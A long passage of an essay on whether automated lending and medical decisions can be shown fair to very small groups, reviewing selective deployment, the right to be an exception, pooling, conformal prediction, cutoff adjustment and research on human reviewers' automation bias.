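The case for delay therefore depends heavily on whether it would help the people who are waiting. Suppose the melanoma app would save 300 light-skinned people during the years it takes to gather images of dark skin. If delay doesn't speed up that work, it saves nobody, however much extra weight dark-skinned patients are given. If the pressure to release the app makes the developer work faster and saves 10 dark-skinned people, delay is better only if each of their lives counts for more than 30 times as much as a light-skinned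 person's. Parfit's view sets no exact weight, but few people would go that high. The answer could easily be different if the groups were similar in size or the tool helped less. Vandersluis and Savulescu admit that DermAssist's large benefit to light-skinned patients is "postulated, but not proven".

Two years later, Savulescu returned to the issue with other colleagues in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish between a tool that makes a disadvantaged group worse off and one that helps it less than it helps other groups. They would also ask how large any harm is, how unequal care already is, and whether the group still has an alternative to AI. They don't think inequality alone is enough reason to give up a large benefit.

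In *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) are less satisfied with selective deployment, which they say has an "obvious fairness cost". They would rather keep the under-served group in the system and lower the threshold at which the system flags a possible cancer. This approach requires an analysis showing that the system misses too many cancers in the group, so it can't help a group too small to analyse.

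### Exclusion that may never end

Some groups are so small that there will never be enough data on them. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that these groups may need human care in the long run, as may patients whose condition is unique. They argue that the main danger for such patients is that a system handles their case by accident and gets it wrong, so the priority is to prevent that. When a group is expensive but possible to include, they want developers to keep collecting data even if each additional patient costs more than the last. The more disadvantaged the group, the smaller the benefit that should justify the expense, and governments may have to help pay.

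Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, argues that human expertise may decline over time, which would harm small groups that remain excluded and depend on it, such as people with rare diseases. If software handles most cases, fewer doctors get regular practice, and there is less reason to train new ones. The excluded patients would then lose the care that was supposed to leave them no worse off. Feldblyum Le Blevennec concludes that preserving this expertise is essential to deploying such systems ethically. The same worry applies to a bank that keeps two loan officers for the few dozen applications a year that its software doesn't decide.

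Selective deployment could also give developers less reason to collect minority data, since a company could sell a version for the majority and make a vague promise about everyone else. Vandersluis and Savulescu take this risk seriously and propose regulation. They say a regulator should check that there is a good scientific reason for releasing the tool in stages, and that the company has a suitable plan for the remaining groups and carries it out on time. Without such a regulator, their case is much weaker, because it relies on the promise of later inclusion to make exclusion tolerable.

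### Knowing whom to exclude

This assumes that a hospital can tell who belongs to the excluded group. A patient's sex is usually in the file, but the people for whom a tool fails may have nothing obvious in common. Vandersluis and Savulescu mention that the breast cancer tool might also lack data on trans women and very young women, and that a hospital could end up with many separate excluded groups. Some software is designed to detect unfamiliar cases, but they doubt that it is reliable enough for high-stakes use in many fields. Where there is no workable way to exclude people, they would delay the tool for everyone until it works reasonably well for underrepresented groups.

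In *Generalization* (2024), a companion paper that Vandersluis co-wrote, Goetz, Seedat and colleagues examine the technical side of this problem and point out that the groups for whom predictions are untrustworthy may not match categories such as sex, age or ethnicity. Knowing that a tool is "validated for women" tells a hospital something about women on average, but the tool could still fail for some of them without anyone noticing. Even the average may be hard to interpret, because existing measures of fairness in clinical AI are fragmented and poorly validated, according to *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, HealthManagement.org's report on a 2026 review by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues.

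Goetz and colleagues add that a method for picking out doubtful cases can fail in the same way as the tool. If the data used to build both include few people like the patient, the tool may be wrong and the method may not flag the case. They therefore recommend that a person always be involved in medium- and high-risk clinical uses where the outcome directly affects a patient. This is a much broader use of human judgment than selective deployment, because it covers well-represented patients too.

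They also distinguish between biological and social reasons for exclusion. Men's hormones give a medical reason to doubt a tool trained on data from women. But if people are missing from the data because hospitals treated them badly, excluding them may continue the same injustice. The distinction is useful in medicine but does little to justify exclusion by a bank, because nothing biological makes one ethnic group's repayments harder to predict than another's. Any shortage of data that isn't explained by the group's small size will therefore have social causes.

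### The right to be an exception

A tool can work well for a group and still be wrong for one of its members. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that nobody should presume that a rule learned from data suits a particular individual, however accurate it is overall. Before using the rule in a way that could harm someone, a decision-maker must take due care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception, with more care required when the possible harm is greater.

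Cen and Raghavan accept that people also generalize and make mistakes, but they give two reasons for treating software differently. The first is that software repeats its mistakes. If a popular hiring system underrates a candidate, she may lose out at every company that uses it, whereas human recruiters make different mistakes and one of them may hire her. The second is that software failures are hard to foresee. Adding a single example to the training data can sometimes completely change a system's predictions.

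The point about repetition is a second reason to demand a guarantee from software and not from a loan officer, and it doesn't depend on human decisions being the starting point. It is strong if every lender buys the same credit score, but weaker if each bank has its own model or if loan officers at different banks share the same prejudice.

US courts already require something similar for the most severe punishments. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court has to consider the character and record of the individual offender. Cen and Raghavan want to extend this individual consideration to serious data-driven decisions, and they propose weighing three things.

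Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. A lending rule that uses an applicant's age, address and occupation is more individualized than one that uses only age and address. But more detail can mean less evidence. If a medical system predicts a patient's outcome from similar past patients, it will have fewer of them to learn from if they must also match the patient's height and weight in every year of life. For the same reason, defining groups by several characteristics at once can leave few or no people in some of them.

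Epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, so better information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance, and nothing anyone could learn today would remove it. If a bank has data on only thirty borrowers from a minority, it has a lot of epistemic uncertainty about the next one. Data on thirty thousand would reduce that uncertainty, but the bank still couldn't know whether that borrower will lose her job next year.

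The more harm a decision can do, the less uncertainty is acceptable. Cen and Raghavan imagine deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will ever commit murder. Even if the prediction used every available fact about the newborn, most people would find the confinement indefensible, because so much of what will shape the child's behavior hasn't happened yet.

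A decision-maker can violate the right without making a mistake. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would happen to be correct, but everyone would have a legitimate complaint. A person who suffers a mistaken decision, however, has no complaint under this right if the decision-maker took enough care. Because a complaint doesn't depend on proving a mistake, the right is useful in lending and bail, where people who are turned down can never prove that they would have repaid or come to court.

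Cen and Raghavan would make decision-makers justify a rule before using it. Decision-makers would have to assess the potential harm, show how individualized the rule is, and show that the decision takes proper account of the remaining uncertainty. A person could later contest the decision by showing that one of these steps was missing. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would take significant resources or disproportionately harm others. The person could then win by proposing a workable alternative.

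Cen and Raghavan think this would have helped Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a secret commercial risk score. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to an individualized sentence. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because using his gender made the score more accurate. Cen and Raghavan reply that accuracy is an average, so it couldn't show that the score was suitable for him.

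None of this necessarily calls for a human decision. Cen and Raghavan say that when there is too much uncertainty, the decision-maker should choose the less harmful outcome, which for a defendant might mean release on bail. In lending, the less harmful outcome is less clear, because refusing someone who would repay does harm and so does lending to someone who can't. Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to others.

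They do see one advantage in human judgment, because a judge can consider a new fact, such as a defendant's dependants, while most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. An ordinary credit score has fixed inputs, but this is less true of a language model, which can read whatever an applicant writes.

### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers whether people should have a right to insist that a human decide their case after a machine has classified them. He focuses on state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, and finds no general justification for this right.

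He first argues that for tasks either a person or a machine can do, the machine will often make fewer errors overall. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that replacing judges' release decisions with machine predictions could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, where pressure from residents led the city in 2018 to give up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. People then chose where to look, and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

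Huq recognizes that the worst errors may fall on people who are already disadvantaged, but he doesn't think human decisions solve this, because people can make more errors and distribute them just as unfairly. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person eventually looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq argues that this error alone doesn't establish that anyone wronged her, since even criminal trials tolerate some wrongful convictions. For him, that depends on whether the system as a whole was flawed. If it was, he would spend scarce resources on testing and repairing it, which helps everyone, before paying people to review one case at a time.

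He is also unconvinced that machines fail to treat people as individuals, because a machine can use detailed information about a person and a human can rely on crude generalizations. The government makes seat belts compulsory because of evidence about the whole population, and he sees no obvious reason to reject similar evidence when predicting whether someone will return to court.

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet the usual standards of its industry.

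These are good arguments against letting everybody opt out of automated decisions, but they are much weaker for very small groups. A system can make fewer errors overall while making more for a group of thirty people, because so small a group barely affects the overall figure. Testing the system won't help them if there is nobody to test it on, and they could not be shown to have received the well-calibrated decision that Huq wants to promise them. Huq himself writes that machine decisions are inappropriate "when there is insufficient historical data". He has in mind cases where the state lacks the data to predict an outcome at all, but the same reasoning extends to a group on which the state has almost no data. However, he regards this as a technical limit on machines, not as a right of the people affected.

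### Protecting groups and protecting individuals

Selective deployment and the right to be an exception can lead to different decisions about the same people. One loan applicant might belong to a minority with thirty past borrowers, and have a steady salary and an ordinary credit history. Another might belong to the majority, but have spent the last ten years caring for a parent, so that the bank's system can make little use of her file. A bank that escalated cases by group would send the first applicant to a loan officer and let the system decide the second applicant's case. Cen and Raghavan would have the bank consider whether its system was suitable for each applicant, and the second might well need more care.

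They say explicitly that exceptions include more than the people who are poorly represented in the training data. A model may be too simple to capture an unusual pattern, conditions may have changed since the bank collected its data, or the fact that makes someone different may not be in the file. Any of these can happen to a member of a large, well-studied group.

The individual approach is harder to put into practice because a bank has no list of exceptions. Cen and Raghavan acknowledge that a decision-maker who knew who the exceptions were could correct the rule for them. Group size is a crude trigger for human review, but a bank can measure it by counting its past borrowers from a minority.

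Vandersluis and Savulescu's reason for excluding a group disappears once a developer has enough data to show that a tool works for that group. But Cen and Raghavan's right would still apply to every member of the group, because no amount of data about other people removes all the uncertainty about one person.

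## The alternative of getting better evidence about small groups

A bank that can't tell whether its system treats a minority fairly could try to find out before it changes who makes the decisions. If it sends the minority's applications to a loan officer instead, it may still not know in ten years whether the system is fair, and it may know little about whether the officer is. Better evidence would also help more people than a review of one file. If the bank learned that its system refuses too many minority applicants who would have repaid, it could correct the system for every later applicant. If the system turned out to be fair, nobody would have to wait weeks for a human decision.

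How much data counts as too little also depends on how the bank analyzes it. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Six patients are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. But a hospital also knows how its system performs for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80, and an analyst who looks at each group in isolation ignores that information.

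This is a good case for trying to get evidence first, provided that there are methods that can get it.

### Collecting more cases

The obvious remedy is to collect more data. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate in advance how many people are needed. One example is a model that predicts whether someone with diabetes will develop a foot ulcer within two years. It sorts patients into eight kinds using three yes-or-no facts: whether the patient has lost feeling in the foot, whether a foot pulse is missing, and whether the patient has had an ulcer or amputation before.

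By the usual rules, 453 patients are enough to develop this model. Those rules only consider how well the model does across the whole population. Riley and colleagues calculate how precise it would be for each kind of patient, using the variance of the predicted risk on the log-odds scale:

variance = (1/n) × x I⁻¹ xᵀ

Here n is the total number of patients, x lists the facts about one patient, and I is the information that an average patient contributes. The second part of the formula tends to be larger for patients with unusual combinations of facts. With 453 patients, the 95% intervals would be 8 percentage points wide on average, but for one uncommon kind of patient, whose true risk is 49%, the interval would run from 28% to 70%. Because of this one kind of patient, the developers would need 9,126 patients, about 20 times as many, to make every interval at most 10 points wide.

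They may not need so much precision. If doctors offer preventive treatment to anyone whose risk is above 6%, a patient with an interval of 28% to 70% should clearly get it, and more data wouldn't change that. If the cutoff is 20%, the hard cases are patients with a true risk of 13%, and data on about 1,224 patients would be enough. Likewise, when a loan applicant's whole interval lies on one side of the bank's cutoff, a shortage of data is a weak reason to send the case to an officer.

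However, while the intervals allow for uncertainty about each fact's weight, they assume that the weight is the same for everyone. If a missed rent payment predicts default in the majority but not in a minority, the minority's intervals could be narrow and wrong.

Even under that assumption, the same dataset can give much less precise predictions for some groups than for others. Riley and colleagues' second example is a model of kidney injury in intensive care, developed on 795 patients. The expected intervals are on average 13 points wide for white patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients.

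These calculations assume that people turn up in their natural proportions, so studying a small group requires a large sample. Suppose a minority's good payers make up 0.3% of a bank's applicants. The bank needs 138 of these good payers to estimate a 10% false negative rate to within 5 points, and it would have to go through 46,000 applications to find them. If it recruits from the minority directly, it needs only the 138, provided that the law allows it to record who belongs to the minority.

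In lending, these data also cost money. To learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, a bank has to lend to some of them and wait. If it lends $5,000 each to 100 of them and 40 default, it could lose up to $200,000. The wait may also be long. Abdulrahman and Trengove, writing about medicine, say that diversifying a dataset can take years or even decades.

None of this works if the region where the bank lends has too few members of the group to recruit. The bank could combine its records with those of lenders elsewhere, or keep very old loans in the sample. But people in another country may face different wages and rents, and loans from the 1970s are a poor guide to who repays today.

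### Borrowing from similar groups

The bank may be able to learn about a small group from groups that resemble it. Statisticians do this with a hierarchical model, which treats the true error rates of the various groups as scattered around a common average. The model pulls each group's observed rate toward the average, and pulls harder when the group is small. This is called pooling. One of the versions that Herlihy and colleagues test is

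estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of cases from the group, σ²/n is the sampling variance of its observed rate, and τ (tau) measures how much true rates vary between groups.

Suppose the average false negative rate across a bank's groups is 10%, and the groups' true rates typically differ from it by 5 points, so τ is 0.05. The bank tests its system on ten good payers from one group, and the system refuses three. σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so w is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.09 / 10), or 0.217. The estimate is 10% plus 0.217 times the 20-point gap between the observed 30% and the average, or 14.3%. If the bank had tested 500 good payers and the system had refused 150, w would be 0.93 and the estimate 28.7%.

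The typical error of the raw rate, based on ten people, is about 9.5 points. Pooling reduces it to 4.4, but nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the group is like the others. If the bank had ignored the ten cases and guessed 10%, its typical error would have been 5 points.

If the assumption is wrong, pooling can hide the difference between groups that the bank is looking for. In this example the assumption carries as much weight as 36 good payers, while the group has only ten real ones. Even if the system refused all ten, the estimated refusal rate would be just under 30%. Ferrara and colleagues start their Bayesian test for small groups from a neutral assumption by default, though an analyst can use historical results instead. Starting from a neutral assumption avoids assuming that the group is like any other, but it leaves very wide intervals.

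Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible method. They predict each group's error rate from characteristics it shares with other groups, such as race, age and sex, and from its members' average medical history. They also allow an adjustment for each group, with a penalty that discourages large adjustments. Every group would keep its own observed rate if there were no penalty, and a very large penalty would give them all the same rate. They choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on data they have held back.

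To test this, they treated almost 74,000 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Their method and two simpler forms of pooling were all substantially more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for groups with 25 members or fewer. But their confidence intervals were at most about 20% narrower than the standard ones. Adding six cases to a group of ten would narrow the interval by the same amount. Another method gave narrower intervals, but these missed the true rate too often. Pooling therefore considerably improves the bank's estimates but barely brings it closer to a fairness guarantee, which depends on the interval.

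Even with pooling, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in the false negative rate. They attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as evidence of equal treatment.

The bank also has to decide which groups are similar. Pooling by sex and by ethnicity works well if the effects of being a woman and of belonging to a minority on the error rate simply add up. It works badly if the problem affects only women from the minority. Pooling would also fail in Buyl and De Bie's example of fairness gerrymandering, because it would pull all four combinations of sex and skin tone toward the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues suggest a statistical test of whether combinations of traits have effects beyond those of the separate traits, but this test also has little power when the combinations are rare.

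### A margin of error for each group

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible outcomes, rather than estimating the system's error rate. The sets are large enough to contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. This share is called the coverage. For a loan, the set might be "will repay", "will default" or both. If it contains both, the prediction is inconclusive, and the bank might escalate the case.

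The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n past cases that the system hasn't learned from. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to what really happened. If the system gave someone an 80% chance of repaying and she repaid, her score is 0.20. If she defaulted, it is 0.80.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position k, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
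4. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gets a set containing only "will repay", because the score for default is 0.80. An applicant with a 60% chance gets a set containing both outcomes.

This works because the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, so when its score is ranked with the n calibration scores, it is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. Assuming no ties, it falls at or below the k-th calibration score with probability k/(n + 1). This holds however good or bad the system is, as long as the new applicants resemble the calibration cases.

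However, conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds only on average across everybody. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for A and never for B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, using only its own past cases to set its threshold.

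Each group then needs a minimum number of cases. The highest position available is k = n, which gives coverage of n/(n + 1). Eight cases give 88.9%, which is too low for a 90% target. Nine cases give exactly 90%, and 19 give 95%. With too few cases for its target, the bank can reach it only by putting every possible outcome in the set, which gives the bank no information.

Nine cases are a bare minimum, because 90% is the average coverage over all the calibration samples the bank might have drawn, and the one it did draw may give lower coverage. The coverage from a given sample follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where n is the number of cases in the sample and l is (n + 1) × 10%, rounded down. For 50 cases this is Beta(46, 5), which has a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

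| Calibration cases from the group | Standard deviation of achieved coverage | Chance that it is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | under 0.1% |

The 2021 introduction recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, far more than a small group can supply. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the usual guarantee controls only average coverage. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues faced this problem in engineering, where a model may have very little data on one part of an aircraft's surface. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), they propose a guarantee about the coverage that a single calibration will achieve.

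Under the Beta distribution, if the bank uses the group's largest score as the threshold, the chance that true coverage is below 90% is 0.9 to the power n for n cases. This drops under 5% at 29 cases. Suppose all 29 are good payers from the minority, and the bank lets its system refuse an applicant only when the set leaves out "will repay". The bank can then be 95% confident that the system will wrongly refuse at most 10% of the minority's good payers. This fairness guarantee takes far fewer than 138 cases.

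However, the largest of the 29 scores may be so high that most applicants get both outcomes, and an officer still has to decide nearly all the cases. The bank can also identify good payers only among the people it lent to, who may not resemble the people it refused.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, a study of Alzheimer's disease from August 2026, shows how separate calibration works for real patients. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast biological markers and memory scores up to four years ahead for 400 people in one research cohort and 658 in another. For each of nine attributes, including age, education, race, genes and severity of symptoms, they picked the subgroup at highest risk. For sex, they picked men, though neither sex was an obvious choice.

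Standard conformal methods gave these subgroups too little coverage in 57 of 68 checks, even though overall coverage was on target. A single threshold for everyone was too low for many of the sicker patients, whose forecasts were more often badly wrong. More data wouldn't fix this, because these patients need a higher threshold. Separate thresholds for each subgroup did even worse, because each subgroup had too few calibration cases. People with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's got 58% coverage when the target was 95%.

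Zhong and colleagues then used nearly all the patients for calibration by dividing them into ten parts and scoring each part with a model that hadn't been trained on it. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per subgroup from about 17 to about 78. They also kept each subgroup's threshold at or above the overall one. Coverage for people with two copies of the variant rose from 58% to 93%, with prediction ranges about 1.6 times as wide as those from a single pooled threshold.

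This restored coverage for nearly every subgroup across the nine attributes. The exceptions were the rarest subgroups, with fewer than 20 calibration cases, and some combinations of attributes. Coverage for people who had both the gene variant and severe symptoms, a group with about 12 calibration cases, stayed near 91%, below the 95% target.

Even the successes are uncertain. The 93% comes from 42 of 45 test visits, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from 82% to 98%, and some of those visits may come from the same person. Reusing cases in this way also weakens the theoretical guarantee to slightly less than 90% for a 95% target, and that guarantee holds only for patients as a whole. The study also provides little evidence on ethnic minorities, since one of the cohorts had only 60 nonwhite participants.

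A May 2026 study of survey data is less encouraging. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das predicted how 4,591 American adults expected AI to affect them, on a five-point scale. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases each, and repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data. The gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points with one threshold for everyone and 14.7 with a separate threshold for each group.

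Much of the gap in any single split is due to chance. Averaged over all 100 splits, separate thresholds raised coverage for Black college graduates, the worst-covered group, from 86.7% to 92.5%, and raised it above 90% for the next two groups. But a threshold based on 45 people changes a lot from one split to the next, and a bank has only one set of past customers. The better coverage also came with vaguer predictions for Black college graduates, whose prediction sets grew by an average of 0.44 answers, out of a possible five.

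Rafe and Das also tried pooling the thresholds by moving each group's threshold toward the overall one, with a weight of n/(n + 50) on the group's own value. This reduced the gap to 13.3 points, barely better than using a single threshold. Pooling also loses the guarantee, because the argument about positions in a line doesn't apply to an averaged threshold.

Better algorithms can't remove the need for cases. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, extend the method to overlapping groups, so that a woman from a minority can count in both. The error in a group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the average number of cases per group, so halving it takes four times as many cases. They show that no method can achieve a better rate in general.

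Equal coverage is also only one part of fairness. A group can have 90% coverage because the prediction sets for most of its members contain both outcomes, while other applicants' sets contain only one. Whether this harms the group depends on what people do with an uncertain prediction.

### Moving the cutoff

The last method is levelling up, which sets a lower cutoff for an under-served group. Abdulrahman and Trengove prefer it to selective deployment. Their main example, bowel cancer screening, doesn't use AI. Screening programs measure the blood in a stool sample and refer people above a cutoff for further investigation, usually a colonoscopy. Women tend to have less blood in their samples, so at any given cutoff the test finds fewer of their cancers. The UK uses a cutoff of 120 micrograms per gram for everyone, while Sweden uses 40 for women and 80 for men.

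According to Abdulrahman and Trengove, Sweden's cutoffs have made cancer detection more equal but have also led to more colonoscopies that find nothing. They think this is worth it because a colonoscopy is fairly safe. They cite a trial in which about 12,000 people had a colonoscopy and none suffered a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. The UK could also equalize detection by raising the cutoff for men, which would need no extra colonoscopies, but they reject this as levelling down.

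Sweden could do this because half the population is female, so there was plenty of evidence that the test was missing cancers in women. For a small group, nobody may know which way the system errs. Abdulrahman and Trengove mention a commercial system for reading mammograms that flags too many suspicious lesions in Black patients. If a hospital assumed the system was missing cancers in these patients and lowered the cutoff for them, it would cause even more false alarms.

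The same could happen in lending. A lower cutoff for minority applicants helps good payers get loans if the bank's system underrates the group, but gives more loans to people who can't repay if the system overrates it. Suppose the false negative rate is 10% for the majority and 15% for the minority. The bank would need to test about 196 of the minority's good payers to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. With 50, it could easily fail to learn the direction of the error.

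Levelling up can be quick, since the bank changes one number and doesn't have to retrain anything, but it can't come before the evidence.

### When nobody can count the training data

Balashankar and Lees based their argument on counting a model's training examples from each group. Such counting is impossible with a large pretrained model, which learns from an enormous collection of text or images before a bank or hospital uses it. A bank that buys access to a language model to assess loan applications can't find out how many people from a minority appear in its training data, or whether what it learned about them is accurate. The model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a group even if the bank has no records of that group.

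The number of training examples then stops being a useful trigger for human review. Riley and colleagues' calculation doesn't help either, because it is for a regression model with a short list of known predictors. The bank can still test the model on its own past cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the results on coverage hold for any pretrained scoring method. The variance of the achieved coverage is at most about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of calibration cases, not training examples.

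Using a pretrained model without further training can help a small group. A bank with thirty borrowers from a minority can then keep all thirty for calibration instead of about ten. Ten cases are barely enough for a 90% target, while thirty are enough for 95%.

Pooling is also possible, since it needs only the model's outputs. Herlihy and colleagues applied their method to commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings with known transcripts, but the recordings came from only 105 speakers. Several recordings of one person provide much less evidence about a group than the same number from different people, so even a large test set can provide very little.

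A pretrained model may do better on test cases that were in its training data than it will on new ones. A bank's private files are less likely to have been in that data than a public dataset such as German Credit. The company that supplies the model may also replace it, and the bank then has to calibrate again on the same few people.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily make small groups easier to calibrate. Rafe and Das found that separate thresholds widened the gap for all three of their models that used information about each person. The thresholds narrowed it only for a baseline that made the same prediction for everyone. But Rafe and Das used small models, and Zhong and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so neither study shows directly how well separate calibration works with a large pretrained model.

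### The groups that remain

All four methods fail for some groups. If a group has five past borrowers and few other members anywhere, the bank can't collect enough cases or calibrate a useful threshold. Pooled estimates would mostly reflect the bank's assumption about which groups are similar, and nobody would know whether to raise or lower the cutoff.

A group of ten applicants could be large enough to test at one bank but too small at another, because the number of cases needed depends on the decision as well as the group. Under Ferrara and colleagues' test, if a system refuses 30% of the whole population, six refusals in a group of ten are enough to show a disadvantage. If it refuses 40%, eight are needed, and if it refuses 90%, even ten refusals are not enough.

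Other groups can't be checked for fairness because nobody has recorded who belongs to them. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution for banks that don't ask applicants about race. Its method finds one threshold that keeps the gap in coverage between groups below a chosen limit, so the bank doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it decides. But the bank still needs to know the group of each calibration case. The method also allows for an uncertainty of 1/(n + 1) in each group, so it can't confirm a gap of 5 points or less for a group with fewer than 19 relevant cases.

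A group that is merely missing from the bank's files may be testable in a few years, but someone has to decide its members' applications in the meantime. Human decisions could help produce the missing evidence. A loan officer who doesn't see the system's score will sometimes lend to people whom the system would have refused, and the bank can then see whether they repay. Once it has enough cases, the bank can reconsider whether the group still needs human review.

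For a group that will always be tiny, the bank can only rely on comparisons of human and automated decisions about larger groups.

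## Whether human reviewers decide more fairly than the system

Comparisons of human reviewers and software on larger groups mostly favour the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policy documents on how public bodies should involve people when they use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others call for officials to have discretion to override the software, or require "meaningful" oversight by someone with the competence and authority to disagree with it. Green finds two flaws in these policies.

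People mostly can't review automated decisions well. Many show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. They may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Many US judges, by contrast, often override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is partly to blame, because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

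The second flaw is that human oversight makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame for its errors. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, once a bank has promised that a loan officer will look at applications from a minority group, it may have less reason to find out whether its system works for that group.

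Green wants agencies to show in a written report that an algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy, and that any human oversight they plan works. An agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report.

Green's criticism of human oversight still leaves room for a human fallback. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. If an algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision calls for discretion, he would leave the decision entirely to people. If only one of these is true, he would still leave it to people until tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. Nobody can show that a system is trustworthy for a group on which it can't be tested, so Green's scheme seems to favour having a loan officer decide without seeing the score. But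 he gives little evidence that people decide fairly on their own, and he accepts that some research has found algorithms more accurate, fair and consistent than public servants.

### Reviewers who see a recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. They then trained software to predict who would do well. In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs of these participants, and paid each professional according to how one of the people they chose had performed.

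Of the professionals, 460 worked without software, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair system and the generic system equally often. Without software, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

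However, the professionals often went against the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices as much with the software as without it, so their decisions reflected their own bias as well as some of the system's.

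The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of this work, recommends continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes. This is sensible for large groups, such as men and women or Italians and Germans, but a group with forty applicants provides too few cases for monitoring, just as it does for testing the system.

People followed software much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four minutes to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick more people from one race than the other. For high-status jobs, the results were:

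| Recommendations shown | Probability of favouring white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices towards them in some conditions. The participants were online volunteers, most with little or no hiring experience, and the candidates' similar qualifications gave them few other reasons to prefer anyone. The professionals in Italy and Germany could use clear differences in education, income and interview scores. If people rely on software most when they have little other basis for a decision, a loan officer who rarely sees applicants from a minority may be especially likely to follow the score.

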